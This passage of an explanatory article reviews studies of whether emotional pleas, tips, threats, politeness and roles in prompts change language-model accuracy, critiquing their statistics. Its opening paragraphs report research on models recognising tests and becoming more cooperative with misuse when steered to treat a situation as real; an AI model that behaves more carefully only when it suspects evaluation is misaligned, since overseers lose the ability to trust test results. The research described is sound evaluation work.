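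Steering can also help test whether the allergy had no effect at first because the model didn't believe the situation was real. If mentioning the allergy starts to improve accuracy once the researcher suppresses the model's representation of a test, and steering with random vectors of the same length doesn't have this effect, disbelief was probably the reason. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes Anthropic researchers trying this kind of suppression on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They made the model mention tests less often by steering with contrasts between "fiction" and "real" scenarios.

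But a change in behaviour after steering can have more than one explanation. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing these representations made that model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic suggests the model may be less careful when it believes a situation is real. It also suggests that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request, in which case the steering would have weakened its ability to spot misuse in both tests and real use.

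## What did the first emotional-prompt experiments find?

The idea that pleading with a model improves its answers comes largely from the 2023 study by Li and colleagues that introduced the sentence about the user's career. Their method, EmotionPrompt, adds one of 11 fixed sentences to an ordinary prompt. They reported that it raised scores by 8.00% on one collection of tasks and 115% on another, and that people rated GPT-4's answers 10.9% better on average.

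Li and colleagues based the sentences on three psychological theories. Self-monitoring theory, which concerns how people adjust their behaviour to social situations, inspired "This is very important to my career" and "You'd better be sure". Social cognitive theory, which emphasises people's belief in their own abilities, inspired "Take pride in your work and give it your best". Cognitive emotion regulation theory, which is about learning to see a challenge in a better light, inspired sentences that ask the model to take another look.

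Some of the 11 sentences have little to do with emotion. One asks only for a confidence score between 0 and 1. The longest says the task is vital to the user's career, but it also asks for a confidence score and a brief explanation. If that sentence improves an answer, the request for an explanation could be the reason.

Li and colleagues tested six models on 45 tasks, most with 100 questions each. Of these, 24 were simple tasks from Instruction Induction, such as making a word plural or adding two numbers. The other 21 came from BIG-Bench, a harder collection that includes spotting logical fallacies. On BIG-Bench, a score of 0 matches random guessing and 100 matches a human expert, so a model that does worse than guessing can score below 0. For each task, the researchers used one baseline prompt written by experts and another generated by a program called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE).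 They also ran the Instruction Induction tasks with and without five worked examples in the prompt.

### Where the 8% and 115% come from

For each model, Li and colleagues report the average score across all 11 sentences and the score with that model's best sentence. The scores below are averages over the six models, and the gains are calculated from those scores.

| Tasks and baseline prompt | Baseline | Average sentence | Best sentence | Gain, average | Gain, best |
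|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, expert | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Instruction Induction, APE | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| Instruction Induction, expert, with examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 4.3% | 9.2% |
| Instruction Induction, APE, with examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 3.7% | 8.4% |
| BIG-Bench, expert | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 4.4% | 17.3% |
| BIG-Bench, APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 117.6% | 212.6% |

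In the last column, the four Instruction Induction gains average 8.00% and the two BIG-Bench gains average 115%, matching both headline figures. The same calculation for the average sentence gives about 2% and 61%.

In the first row, the average sentence made almost no difference overall and lowered the scores of three of the six models. GPT-4 fell from 80.75 to 78.96, and BLOOM and Flan-T5-Large also scored lower. Vicuna gained 5.65 points, while the average of the other five models fell by 0.7 points. When the expert prompts came with examples, the average sentence helped all six models.

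The 115% depends heavily on the last row, where the baseline was only 2.39. A five-point gain more than triples that score but still leaves it below the 10.16 that the models achieved with the experts' prompt and no emotional sentence. A user with a poor prompt would have done better to rewrite it than to add an emotional sentence. Percentage gains also become meaningless for scores this close to zero. Llama 2's BIG-Bench score with the expert prompts rose from 0.06 to an average of 1.56, which is 26 times higher but only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

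Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, criticised the study for basing its claims on the best-performing sentence. They calculated an average gain of 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% overall, and found no significant gain in their own trial with newer models. Their BIG-Bench figure is far below 61% because it matches the row for expert prompts alone. Their objection that 45 tasks are too few is less convincing, since most of the tasks contain 100 questions. Li and colleagues did publish the averages, but their abstract gives only the larger figures.

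### Why the best of 11 looks better than it is

A researcher could report a 16% improvement even if none of the 11 sentences had any effect. If a model's true accuracy is 50% with every sentence, luck typically moves its score on a 100-question test by about 5 points. If she tests each sentence on a fresh set of 100 questions, the best score will be about 58% on average, which is 8 points, or 16%, above the true accuracy.

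The highest of 11 scores lies on average about 1.6 standard deviations above their mean, where the standard deviation measures how far scores typically are from the mean. In the example, 1.6 × 5 gives the extra 8 points. This assumes that the sentences are equally good and that luck affects each score independently, with scores following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread. The advantage grows slowly with the number of attempts, from 1.03 standard deviations for 4 scores to 1.77 for 16, according to Hu and Tang (2026) in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

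Li and colleagues tested every sentence on the same tasks, so the 11 scores were not independent. An easy set of questions would raise all of them without making any one sentence stand out. Hu and Tang's model therefore separates the error that all candidates share from the error specific to each one, and only the second kind inflates the top candidate's lead over the others.

In the first row of the table, the best sentence beats the average sentence by 3.26 points. If the sentences were equally good, independent errors with a standard deviation of about 2 points would be enough to produce this gap. Some sentences may also have been better than others, since asking for a confidence score is different from telling the model to take pride in its work, but the published averages can't separate real differences from luck.

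*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that using the same data to choose a prompt and to report its performance biases the result. If Li and colleagues had chosen the best sentence on half the questions and scored it on the other half, luck on the first half would not have inflated the result.

The bias can be large. Hu and Tang had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Those models chose among new rewrites many times, so we can't use these results to estimate how much of EmotionPrompt's gain is luck.

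Li and colleagues' results offer a rough test of whether the same sentence works best across benchmarks. "This is very important to my career" came first on Instruction Induction but did poorly on BIG-Bench, where a long sentence asking for a confidence score and an explanation did best. They conclude that different tasks need different sentences. That may be true, but a sentence that came first partly by luck would also tend to do worse on new tasks. Either way, someone who doesn't know which sentence suits their task should expect a gain closer to the average than to the best.

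### Truthfulness and human ratings

Li and colleagues also tested three models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit false answers. Separate models judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The table gives the share of answers that passed.

| Model | True: baseline / average / best | Informative: baseline / average / best |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75% / 80% / 87% | 53% / 68% / 94% |
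| Vicuna | 77% / 82% / 100% | 32% / 5% / 22% |
| Flan-T5-Large | 54% / 54% / 77% | 42% / 38% / 48% |

The paper reports average improvements of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness. Both figures match the percentage-point gain from each model's baseline to its best score, averaged over the models. When scores are averaged over the emotional sentences instead, truthfulness rises by about 3 points and informativeness falls by about 5.

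The reported gains in truthfulness and informativeness also came from different sentences, even within a single model. ChatGPT was most informative when asked for a confidence score, but only 61% of those answers were true, well below its baseline. With another sentence, all of Vicuna's answers were true but none were informative. An answer such as "I don't know" counts as true, so Vicuna could have got this result by declining to answer.

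In the human study, GPT-4 answered each of 30 questions twice, once with an emotional sentence in the prompt and once without. Most of the questions invited false or biased answers, and five asked for poems or summaries. The 106 participants, mostly students, rated both answers from 1 to 5 for quality, truthfulness and responsibility. On average, they preferred the answers to the emotional prompts, and Li and colleagues found that those prompts did worse on only two questions.

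These ratings are better evidence of a change in style than of greater effort. Many answers to emotional prompts were longer, and some gave a confidence score followed by a numbered list of reasons, as requested in the longest sentence. An answer needed illustrative examples to earn the top mark for quality, so asking for an explanation was likely to help, and a neutral request for reasons might have helped just as much.

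Some answers also repeated the sentiments of the added sentence. When asked whether women should handle garbage sorting because men are careless, GPT-4 said that everyone should, then praised challenges as an opportunity for growth, which closely matches one of the 11 added sentences. Li and colleagues cite this answer as a sign of greater responsibility. A poem about the moon included the line "In your light, I seek my career, my purpose, my ambition". Lines like this could also have shown participants which answer came from the emotional prompt.

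In one of the two failures, GPT-4 called eating watermelon seeds "completely safe" instead of "generally safe". Li and colleagues suggest that its language became more definite because the prompt stressed the importance of the question and the need to be sure. Framing could plausibly have this effect, but the shopkeeper would be worse off if a plea made the model sound more certain without making it more accurate.

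Adding participants also doesn't make up for having few answers. If GPT-4 happened to write an unusually good poem after the emotional prompt, all 106 people would rate that same poem. Generating several answers to each prompt would show how much the quality varies by chance.

### What the gradient analysis measures

To explain why EmotionPrompt works, Li and colleagues used a method described in *PromptRobust* (2023) to measure how sensitive Flan-T5-Large's output was to each word in a prompt. The method computes the gradient of the model's loss for each word. The loss is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, and the gradient indicates how the loss would change if the numbers representing the word changed slightly. The method then rescales the sizes of the gradients within each prompt so that the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 1.

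Words such as "sure", "success" and "confidence" scored highly, and the original instruction often scored higher when an emotional sentence followed it. Li and colleagues conclude that positive words contribute more to the output and that emotional sentences enrich the model's representation of the instruction.

But a gradient's size shows only how sensitive the loss is to small changes in a word, and those changes could make the answer better or worse. The word "not" might score highly in many prompts without being motivational. "Confidence" is also a doubtful example of a positive word, because the 11 sentences use it only to ask for a confidence score.

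The rescaling also distorts comparisons between prompts. Suppose the gradients for three words in an instruction have sizes 2, 3 and 4, which become 0, 0.5 and 1 after rescaling. Adding a word with a gradient of size 1 changes the original three scores to 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Two of the words now appear more important, although their gradients haven't changed. Higher scores for the instruction therefore don't by themselves show that the model represents it more richly.

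Flan-T5-Large was also an odd choice for explaining the improvement. Li and colleagues chose it because it was small and openly available, but its best sentence helped it less than any other model's did in the first row of the table, and the average sentence made it worse. To test for something like motivation, a researcher would have to intervene on the model's activations, as in the emotion vector experiments. Li and colleagues point out that their conclusion conflicts with research on people, whose reasoning doesn't simply improve when somebody adds an emotional remark.

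### Discouragement seems to work too

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried the opposite approach in *NegativePrompt*, a paper presented at IJCAI, a major AI conference. They wrote ten negative sentences, including "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set" and "Everyone else managed to do it; why can't you?". They tested these sentences on the same 45 tasks with five of the six models, all but BLOOM, and reported gains of 12.89% on Instruction Induction and 46.25% on BIG-Bench.

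These figures also come from the best sentences. The same calculation as before gives gains of about 3% and 19% for the average sentence. With the expert prompts and no examples, the average sentence made four of the five models worse on Instruction Induction, but it improved all five when examples were included.

GPT-4 is the best model for comparing the two studies because its baseline scores were similar in most settings. The table shows the change in its score, in points, averaged across each study's sentences.

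| Tasks and baseline prompt | EmotionPrompt | NegativePrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, expert | −1.79 | +0.36 |
| Instruction Induction, APE | −0.16 | +1.22 |
| Instruction Induction, expert, with examples | +1.99 | +2.33 |
| Instruction Induction, APE, with examples | +0.67 | +2.11 |
| BIG-Bench, expert | +1.18 | +2.18 |
| BIG-Bench, APE | +7.97 | +7.35 |

The negative sentences did better in five of the six settings, though mostly by small margins. Both kinds helped far more with the APE prompts on BIG-Bench than anywhere else. Those gains are averages across sentences, so they can't be explained by choosing the best one. If telling GPT-4 to believe in itself and telling it that the task is beyond its ability have nearly the same effect, the emotional content probably isn't what helps. The APE prompts may have lacked something that almost any extra sentence supplied, such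 as a clearer sign that the model should answer.

Wang and colleagues explain their results with theories in which discomfort, competition and stress can motivate people to do better. Together, the two papers can explain an improvement after either praise or an insult, so an improvement is weak evidence for either paper's psychological explanation. Both kinds of sentence may also just signal that the task is important or difficult.

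Neutral sentences would help to separate these explanations. A researcher could add "The shop closes at six on Thursdays" to some prompts and "This doesn't matter, so don't try too hard" to others. If both raised GPT-4's score on the APE prompts by 7 points, neither motivation nor importance would be needed to explain the gain. The closest comparison in either study is Li and colleagues' test of "Let's think step by step" as a rival technique. It lowered GPT-4's score from 80.75 to 59.72 in the first setting, so an unemotional sentence can evidently change a score by much more than the average emotional one does.

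The baselines are another reason for caution. On Instruction Induction with the expert prompts and examples, Llama 2 scored 5.08 without an emotional sentence in the first study and 59.39 in the second. The studies may have used different versions of the model or scored its answers differently. The 5.08 is especially strange because the same model scored 33.46 without examples, which should have made the tasks harder. Cheng Li and Jindong Wang worked on both studies, so NegativePrompt isn't an independent replication. In later trials, *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* found that the small effects of fixed emotional openings also varied with the task, the model and the emotion.

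## Do emotional appeals, tips, threats and tone make recent models more accurate?

Popular ideas for getting more out of a chatbot included EmotionPrompt and promising it a tip. In May 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton School, tested tips, threats and the sentence about the user's career on five models from Google and OpenAI. None of these additions reliably made the models more accurate.

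### Tips and threats

The researchers used two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with a doctorate in the subject score about 65%. The second set was 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, with ten options each. Each model answered every question 25 times with nothing added to the prompt and 25 times with each of eight additions.

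Two additions offered a tip, one of a thousand dollars and the other of a trillion. Three were threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. The sixth was the career sentence, and the last two were longer. One was an email threatening to shut the model down and replace it unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. The other told the model that it was an expert who desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its own work, and that it would earn a billion dollars for doing well.

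Testing eight additions on five models and two sets of questions gave 80 comparisons with the baseline. If the additions had no effect, about four of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Fifteen were significant, 14 of them in the two Gemini models and one in OpenAI's o4-mini. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had none. The Gemini models therefore probably reacted to some of the additions, but their scores did not always improve. The email sharply lowered both models' scores on the engineering questions because the models responded to it instead of answering the questions.

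Gemini 2.0 Flash had the largest gain, nearly 10 points on the engineering questions, when the prompt included the story about the mother's cancer. No other model had a similar gain. The story also mentions expertise and the danger of unchecked work, so the gain may have nothing to do with the money or the mother's illness.

The career sentence changed the same model's GPQA score by 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.5). This was apparently an improvement, judging by the order in which the report lists the two conditions. It is the most favorable result here for adding such a sentence, but it applies to only one of five models.

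### Large swings on single questions

Accuracy on some individual questions changed far more than average accuracy did. On GPQA, the changes ranged from a 36-point gain to a 28-point loss, and on the engineering questions from a 28-point gain to a 35-point loss. Meincke and colleagues conclude that a prompt can help or hurt on a particular question, but that nobody can predict which it will do.

Luck could explain much of this, because 25 trials per question is not many. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly with either prompt, the difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of about 14 points. Across 198 such questions, the largest gain would average about 39 points by luck alone. Real tests include many questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong, and those scores vary less, so the largest lucky gain would be somewhat smaller. Still,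 a gain of 36 points isn't surprising. Even if the prompts were equally good, testing each question separately at the 5% level would produce about ten false positives. The researchers could rerun the questions with the largest swings, since a lucky swing would mostly disappear.

*Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same group, gives better evidence that wording affects accuracy on individual questions. GPT-4o answered each GPQA question 100 times after "Please answer the following question" and 100 times after "I order you to answer the following question". On some questions, accuracy differed by as much as 60 percentage points, in both directions. With 100 trials per wording, luck would rarely produce a difference much above 20 points. But the differences balanced out across the whole set, so neither wording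 made the model more accurate overall.

The earlier experiment also set the model's temperature to 0, so the model nearly always chose the most probable next token. If two answers are almost equally probable, a tiny change in the prompt can reverse most of the 100 replies. A swing of 60 points may therefore come from a very small change inside the model.

### How many questions does a trial need?

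Most of the effects in this research are only a few points, and small effects need very large trials. Suppose an added sentence raises a model's true accuracy from 80% to 81%. If a researcher gives one set of questions to the model with the sentence and a different set without it, she needs about 25,000 answers in each condition:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.81 × 0.19) / 0.01² ≈ 24,600

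The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives her 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The middle term measures how much individual answers vary, and 0.01 is the one-point improvement.

Using the same questions in both conditions is more efficient, because some questions are hard with any prompt and that difficulty cancels out. What matters then is how many questions change outcome. If 5.5% go from wrong to right and 4.5% go from right to wrong, 10% change and the net gain is one point. She then needs about 7,800 questions:

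n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 7,800

Asking each question repeatedly averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it can't replace new questions. The Wharton researchers collected 4,950 answers per prompt from each model on GPQA, but from only 198 questions. The margin of error on the career sentence's effect was about 2.5 points, whereas it would have been at most 2.0 if all the answers had been independent.

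With that margin, the trial would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a true effect smaller than about 2.5 points, and would reach an 80% chance only for effects of about 3.6 points or more. The Wharton results are therefore good evidence against the large benefits that people claim for tips and threats. They can't rule out a benefit of one point, though a user would hardly notice one.

### Emotional openings

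*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, whose authors are mostly at Harvard, examines the user's own feelings instead of promises or threats. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a short opening sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" The main experiment tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six benchmarks covering arithmetic, general reasoning, medicine, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations.

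Most scores stayed close to the baseline. A separate analysis of four models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, compared emotional openings with paraphrases of the question. The ranges below are across the six emotions.

| Model | No emotion | Emotional sentence before the question | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0% | 94.6–95.4% | 88.4–93.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 92.9–94.9% | 87.0–92.2% |
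| Llama 3.3 | 95.0% | 94.6–95.1% | 87.2–93.3% |
| Qwen3 | 93.9% | 93.7–94.2% | 86.7–92.7% |

GSM8K's standard test has 1,319 problems, so DeepSeek's best and worst emotional openings differ by only about ten correct answers. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end made little difference. Paraphrasing gave lower accuracy than the baseline for every model and every emotion.

The paraphrases may have been worse questions, so these results don't establish that wording matters more than emotion. The "surprise" version did worst in all four models, lowering each one's score by between 6.6 and 7.8 points. If some of the rewrites lost a number or blurred a condition, scores would drop by similar amounts in every model. Ruling this out would require checking that the paraphrased problems still had the same answers.

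On medical questions, stronger emotional wording changed accuracy only modestly, and not consistently in one direction. The researchers compared "I am afraid" with "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for the other emotions. Four graduate students also wrote openings by hand, and Qwen3-14B scored about the same with these as with the openings GPT-4o wrote. That comparison used just 219 medical questions, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

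The effects varied most on SocialIQA, which asks about people's intentions and reactions in everyday situations. The same emotion could help one model and hurt another. The paper suggests that emotional context interacts with reasoning about people. For example, a model might treat the user's anger as part of the story. But social questions tend to have less clear-cut answers than arithmetic problems, so any extra sentence might change more of the model's answers.

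Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, also found small effects on accuracy in GPT-4o mini. Encouragement written by people gave the largest gain, from 91% to 93%, and anger made almost no difference. They ran no significance tests. Encouragement written by GPT-4o mini itself also made the model's feedback on users' arguments, solutions and poems more positive, so the shopkeeper could get more praise without better advice. Encouragement written by people didn't have this effect consistently.

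### Choosing an emotion for each question

An average effect near zero could hide larger effects that cancel out. If a frightened opening helped on half of the questions and hurt on the rest, someone who knew which questions it helped could use it only on those. The Harvard-led researchers built a system called EmotionRL to try this.

The researchers first ran a model on every training question six times, once for each emotion, and recorded whether each answer was correct. A separate program converted each question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A small neural network then learned to predict from these numbers which emotions would lead to a correct answer.

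For each training question, the network's target gives more weight to the emotions that led to the correct answer. If two of the six emotions did, each of those gets about 29% and each of the other four gets about 11%. If all six worked, or none did, every emotion gets the same weight, so the question doesn't train the network to rank one above another. For a new question, EmotionRL uses the emotion the network ranks highest, and the model answers once.

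EmotionRL matched or beat the average fixed emotion on all five benchmarks that had training questions. The paper describes this as the clearest evidence that the variation between emotions is "not merely noise".

That is reasonable evidence that the variation isn't pure luck, because the researchers tested EmotionRL on new questions, where a pattern that arose by luck in the training questions wouldn't normally help. However, the average fixed emotion is easy to beat. Suppose five emotions leave accuracy at 80% and disgust lowers it to 74%, so the average is 79%. A network that never chose disgust would score 80%, even if it otherwise ignored the question. A fairer comparison would be with whichever single emotion did best on the training questions.

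The network may also be selecting openings based on something other than emotion. GPT-4o saw each question before writing its openings, and some openings describe the question. For one medical question, the happy opening was "I'm absolutely thrilled to tackle this ethical dilemma with you!", while the angry one mentioned only "this situation". If the happy opening helped, it could be because it identified the question as an ethical one.

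The paper's results suggest that the effect of an added sentence is partly predictable, but they don't show whether the emotion makes it so. To find out, the researchers could have trained the same network to choose among six neutral sentences, which might work just as well if some wordings happen to suit some kinds of question. The paper compares EmotionRL with prompts that have no opening and with the average fixed emotion, but it reports no such test.

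### Politeness and rudeness

Studies of politeness have reported conflicting results. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared eight levels of politeness and found that rude prompts often made models less accurate. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) found that GPT-4o was more accurate when prompts were rude. A longer paper by the same authors, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026), repeated that test and added a larger one. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three other models and found only small differences. The table shows the gap between the best and worst tones in each test.

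| Study | Model | Questions | Best tone | Worst tone | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 5,700 | Most polite | Rudest | 8.1 |
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-4 | 5,700 | Level 4 of 8 | Level 3 of 8 | 5.2 |
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-2-70B | 5,700 | Level 7 of 8 | Rudest | 26.8 |
| Dobariya and Kumar, 2025 | GPT-4o | 50 | Very rude | Very polite | 4.0 |
| Dobariya and Kumar, 2026 | GPT-4o | 50 | Very rude | Neutral | 2.2 |
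| Dobariya and Kumar, 2026 | GPT-4o | 570 | Neutral | Threatening | 2.1 |
| Cai and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 1,015 | Neutral | Very rude | 1.9 |

GPT-4's best and worst prompts differed by 5.2 points, a gap much too large to be luck with 5,700 questions, but politeness probably didn't cause it. Those two prompts were next to each other in the middle of the politeness scale, and the rudest prompt scored higher than the most polite one (76.5% compared with 75.8%). Yin and colleagues used only one prompt for each level, so their results can't separate the effect of politeness from the effect of a prompt's particular wording.

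Llama 2's collapse needs a different explanation. At the rudest level, the assistant version scored 28.4%, barely better than guessing among four options, while the base version scored 51.2%, close to its 54.7% at the most polite level. The additional training that turned the model into an assistant must therefore have caused most of the drop. The assistant version often refused to respond to the rudest prompt in another of the study's tasks, and it may have done the same here.

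The effects also depended on the language. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 did best at the second-rudest level. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) rates the quality of responses, not their accuracy, across 22,500 prompt-response pairs in three languages. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11%, but the benefit varied across models and languages.

The evidence that rudeness makes GPT-4o more accurate is weak, because a 4-point gap on 50 questions is a difference of only two questions. Dobariya and Kumar ran the questions ten times and got very small p-values, but their tests compared the ten runs. The results therefore suggest that GPT-4o would probably show the same pattern on these 50 questions again, but they don't show whether it would do so on different ones.

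Fifty questions are too few to answer the second question. If 10% of the answers changed between right and wrong, that would be five answers. Even if all five changed from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, about 6% of the time, which isn't significant at the 5% level.

The February 2026 repeat didn't reproduce the steady rise in accuracy with rudeness either. On the same 50 questions, GPT-4o scored 82.2% with very polite prompts, 80.4% with neutral ones and 82.6% with very rude ones.

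Cai and colleagues used a better analysis, calculating their margins of error across questions. They ran 54 comparisons between tones on six subjects and found four significant differences, when about three would be expected by chance. But very rude prompts did worse in 27 of the 36 comparisons that involved them and better in five. These comparisons overlap, since each very rude result appears in two of them, but they suggest that insulting a model is slightly more likely to lower its accuracy than to raise it.

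### The same models, threatened twice

Dobariya and Kumar's larger test used 570 questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models, and added threats and extravagant flattery to the five original tones. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11.1 points, and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 10.4. Both are small models, but the losses are too large to dismiss as luck, so tone can affect the accuracy of some recent models.

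Two months later, the same researchers used the same models and questions in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026). The table shows how each model's accuracy with a threat differed from its accuracy with a neutral prompt.

| Model | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 | −1.6 |
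| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 | −1.2 |

In the second test, the effect changed direction in three of the four models, and GPT-5-nano's large loss disappeared. For this test, the researchers told the models to reason step by step, used different threats and gave the neutral prompt its own opening sentence. Any of these changes could be responsible. Reasoning seems a likely cause for GPT-5-nano, whose accuracy with threats rose from 71% to 87%, but the experiments can't confirm this. Someone who chose a tone for Gemini 2.5 Flash based on the first paper would have chosen the wrong one for the second test.

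None of these trials tested a model released in 2026. Even *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026) uses versions of two small older models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B. It places sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences before or after factual questions, and the DeepSeek model was more stable.

Newer models may be harder to influence, but tests on easy questions can't establish that. On Dobariya and Kumar's 50 questions, GPT-5-nano scored over 99% with every tone, so no tone could raise its score much. The same model was quite sensitive to tone on the harder MMLU questions. A threat might also fail to affect a newer model because the model doesn't treat the threat as real.

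### Would any sentence do?

Changing a prompt without changing its meaning can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as the spacing and punctuation around the question. On LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats. This is an extreme case from an older model, but the sensitivity remained with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, much as the effects of emotional openings and tones varied between models.

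This is another reason to compare emotional sentences with neutral ones. The neutral sentences should be about the same length as the emotional ones and in the same position. A researcher needs several of them because each will have its own quirks. The scores below are invented.

| Added sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| The shop closes at six on Thursdays. | 80.9% |
| There is a bus stop outside the shop. | 79.7% |
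| The counter is next to the window. | 80.6% |
| This is very important to my career. | 80.8% |

The career sentence appears to help by 0.8 points compared with no sentence. But the sentence about closing time did slightly better, so these results give no reason to think the emotion helped. To make that case, the researcher would need to find that several emotional sentences did better on average than several neutral ones, by more than the usual variation between sentences. She would also need thousands of questions to measure differences this small.

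The Wharton trial, the politeness study by Cai and colleagues and the Harvard-led study all used baselines with no added sentence. Kumar and Dobariya's second test came closer to a proper control because all seven openings were 18 to 25 words long. Accuracy varied by only 0.8 to 3.0 points, depending on the model. Reply length varied much more, by up to 44% in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the researchers conclude that tone affects how much a model costs to use.

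But their openings also differed in what they asked for. The neutral one asked for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option". The rude one told the model not to "give any extra text", and the very rude one wanted an answer "without any useless commentary". The polite ones made no such request. GPT-4o's replies were shortest with the rude opening, averaging 223 tokens, compared with 291 for the flattering one. It may just have been following instructions. The neutral and emotional sentences in a comparison should therefore match in length and leave the task unchanged.

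## Does it help to give reasons, assign a role or treat the model as a collaborator?

A test of tone is fair only if the added sentence leaves the task unchanged. Outside an experiment, a user may want a sentence that changes the task. A model that reads "This summary is for a surgeon about to operate" can infer that drug allergies belong at the top and that a childhood ear infection doesn't matter. "Do your best, partner" gives the model no such information, so it could help only through something like motivation.

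A researcher can separate the two with four versions of one request.

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Plain | Summarise this patient's record. |
| Purpose | Summarise this patient's record. It's for a surgeon about to operate. |
| Encouragement | Summarise this patient's record. Do your best, partner. |
| Both | Summarise this patient's record. It's for a surgeon about to operate. Do your best, partner. |

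Comparing "purpose" with "plain" isolates the effect of saying what the summary is for, and comparing "encouragement" with "plain" isolates the effect of encouragement. Comparing "both" with "purpose" shows whether encouragement adds anything once the model has been told about the surgeon. If encouragement adds two useful facts to the plain summary but none to the surgeon's, it was probably acting as a vague request for more detail, which stating the purpose made unnecessary.

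The purpose also raises the stakes, because a bad summary could harm the patient. To check whether the model is responding only to the stakes, the researcher could replace the surgeon with a physiotherapist planning exercises. A model that uses the information should now mention how far the patient can bend her knee and leave out her reaction to an anaesthetic. A model that responds only to high stakes might write more carefully for the surgeon but choose much the same facts for both readers.

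### What the laboratories advise

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the current Claude models, recommends explaining why an instruction matters. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and won't know how to pronounce them. A model that knows about the speech engine could also avoid emojis, which the original rule doesn't cover.

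The advice is plausible, but Anthropic gives no measurements to support it. The new version also drops the capital letters, so a developer who saw an improvement couldn't attribute it to the explanation alone. A better test would include a reason with no wider implications, such as "Our founder dislikes ellipses". If the speech-engine reason also reduced emojis and the founder reason didn't, the model must have used the information in the speech-engine reason.

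OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the desired outcome, the context and the audience, again without test results. It also suggests keeping "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules that have no exceptions. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 may use a tool too often if the prompt says "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...", and suggests "Use this tool when..." instead. If Anthropic is right, forceful wording affects how readily these models act, which is a different outcome from whether their answers are correct.

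### Expert roles and accuracy

Both guides also recommend giving the model a role. Developers usually do this in the system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before the user's first message. Anthropic claims that even a single sentence assigning a role changes the model's behaviour and tone, and gives the example of a coding assistant that specialises in Python.

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tested whether assigning a model a role makes it more accurate. They used 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as "mother". Nine open models from the Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

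Compared with no role, most roles made no significant difference to accuracy, some lowered it, and none significantly improved it. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than other roles.

Zheng and colleagues also compared "You are a lawyer" with "You are talking to a lawyer". Naming the audience gave significantly higher accuracy than assigning the role, but the difference was small. MMLU is a poor test of audience information because the correct option is the same whoever asks.

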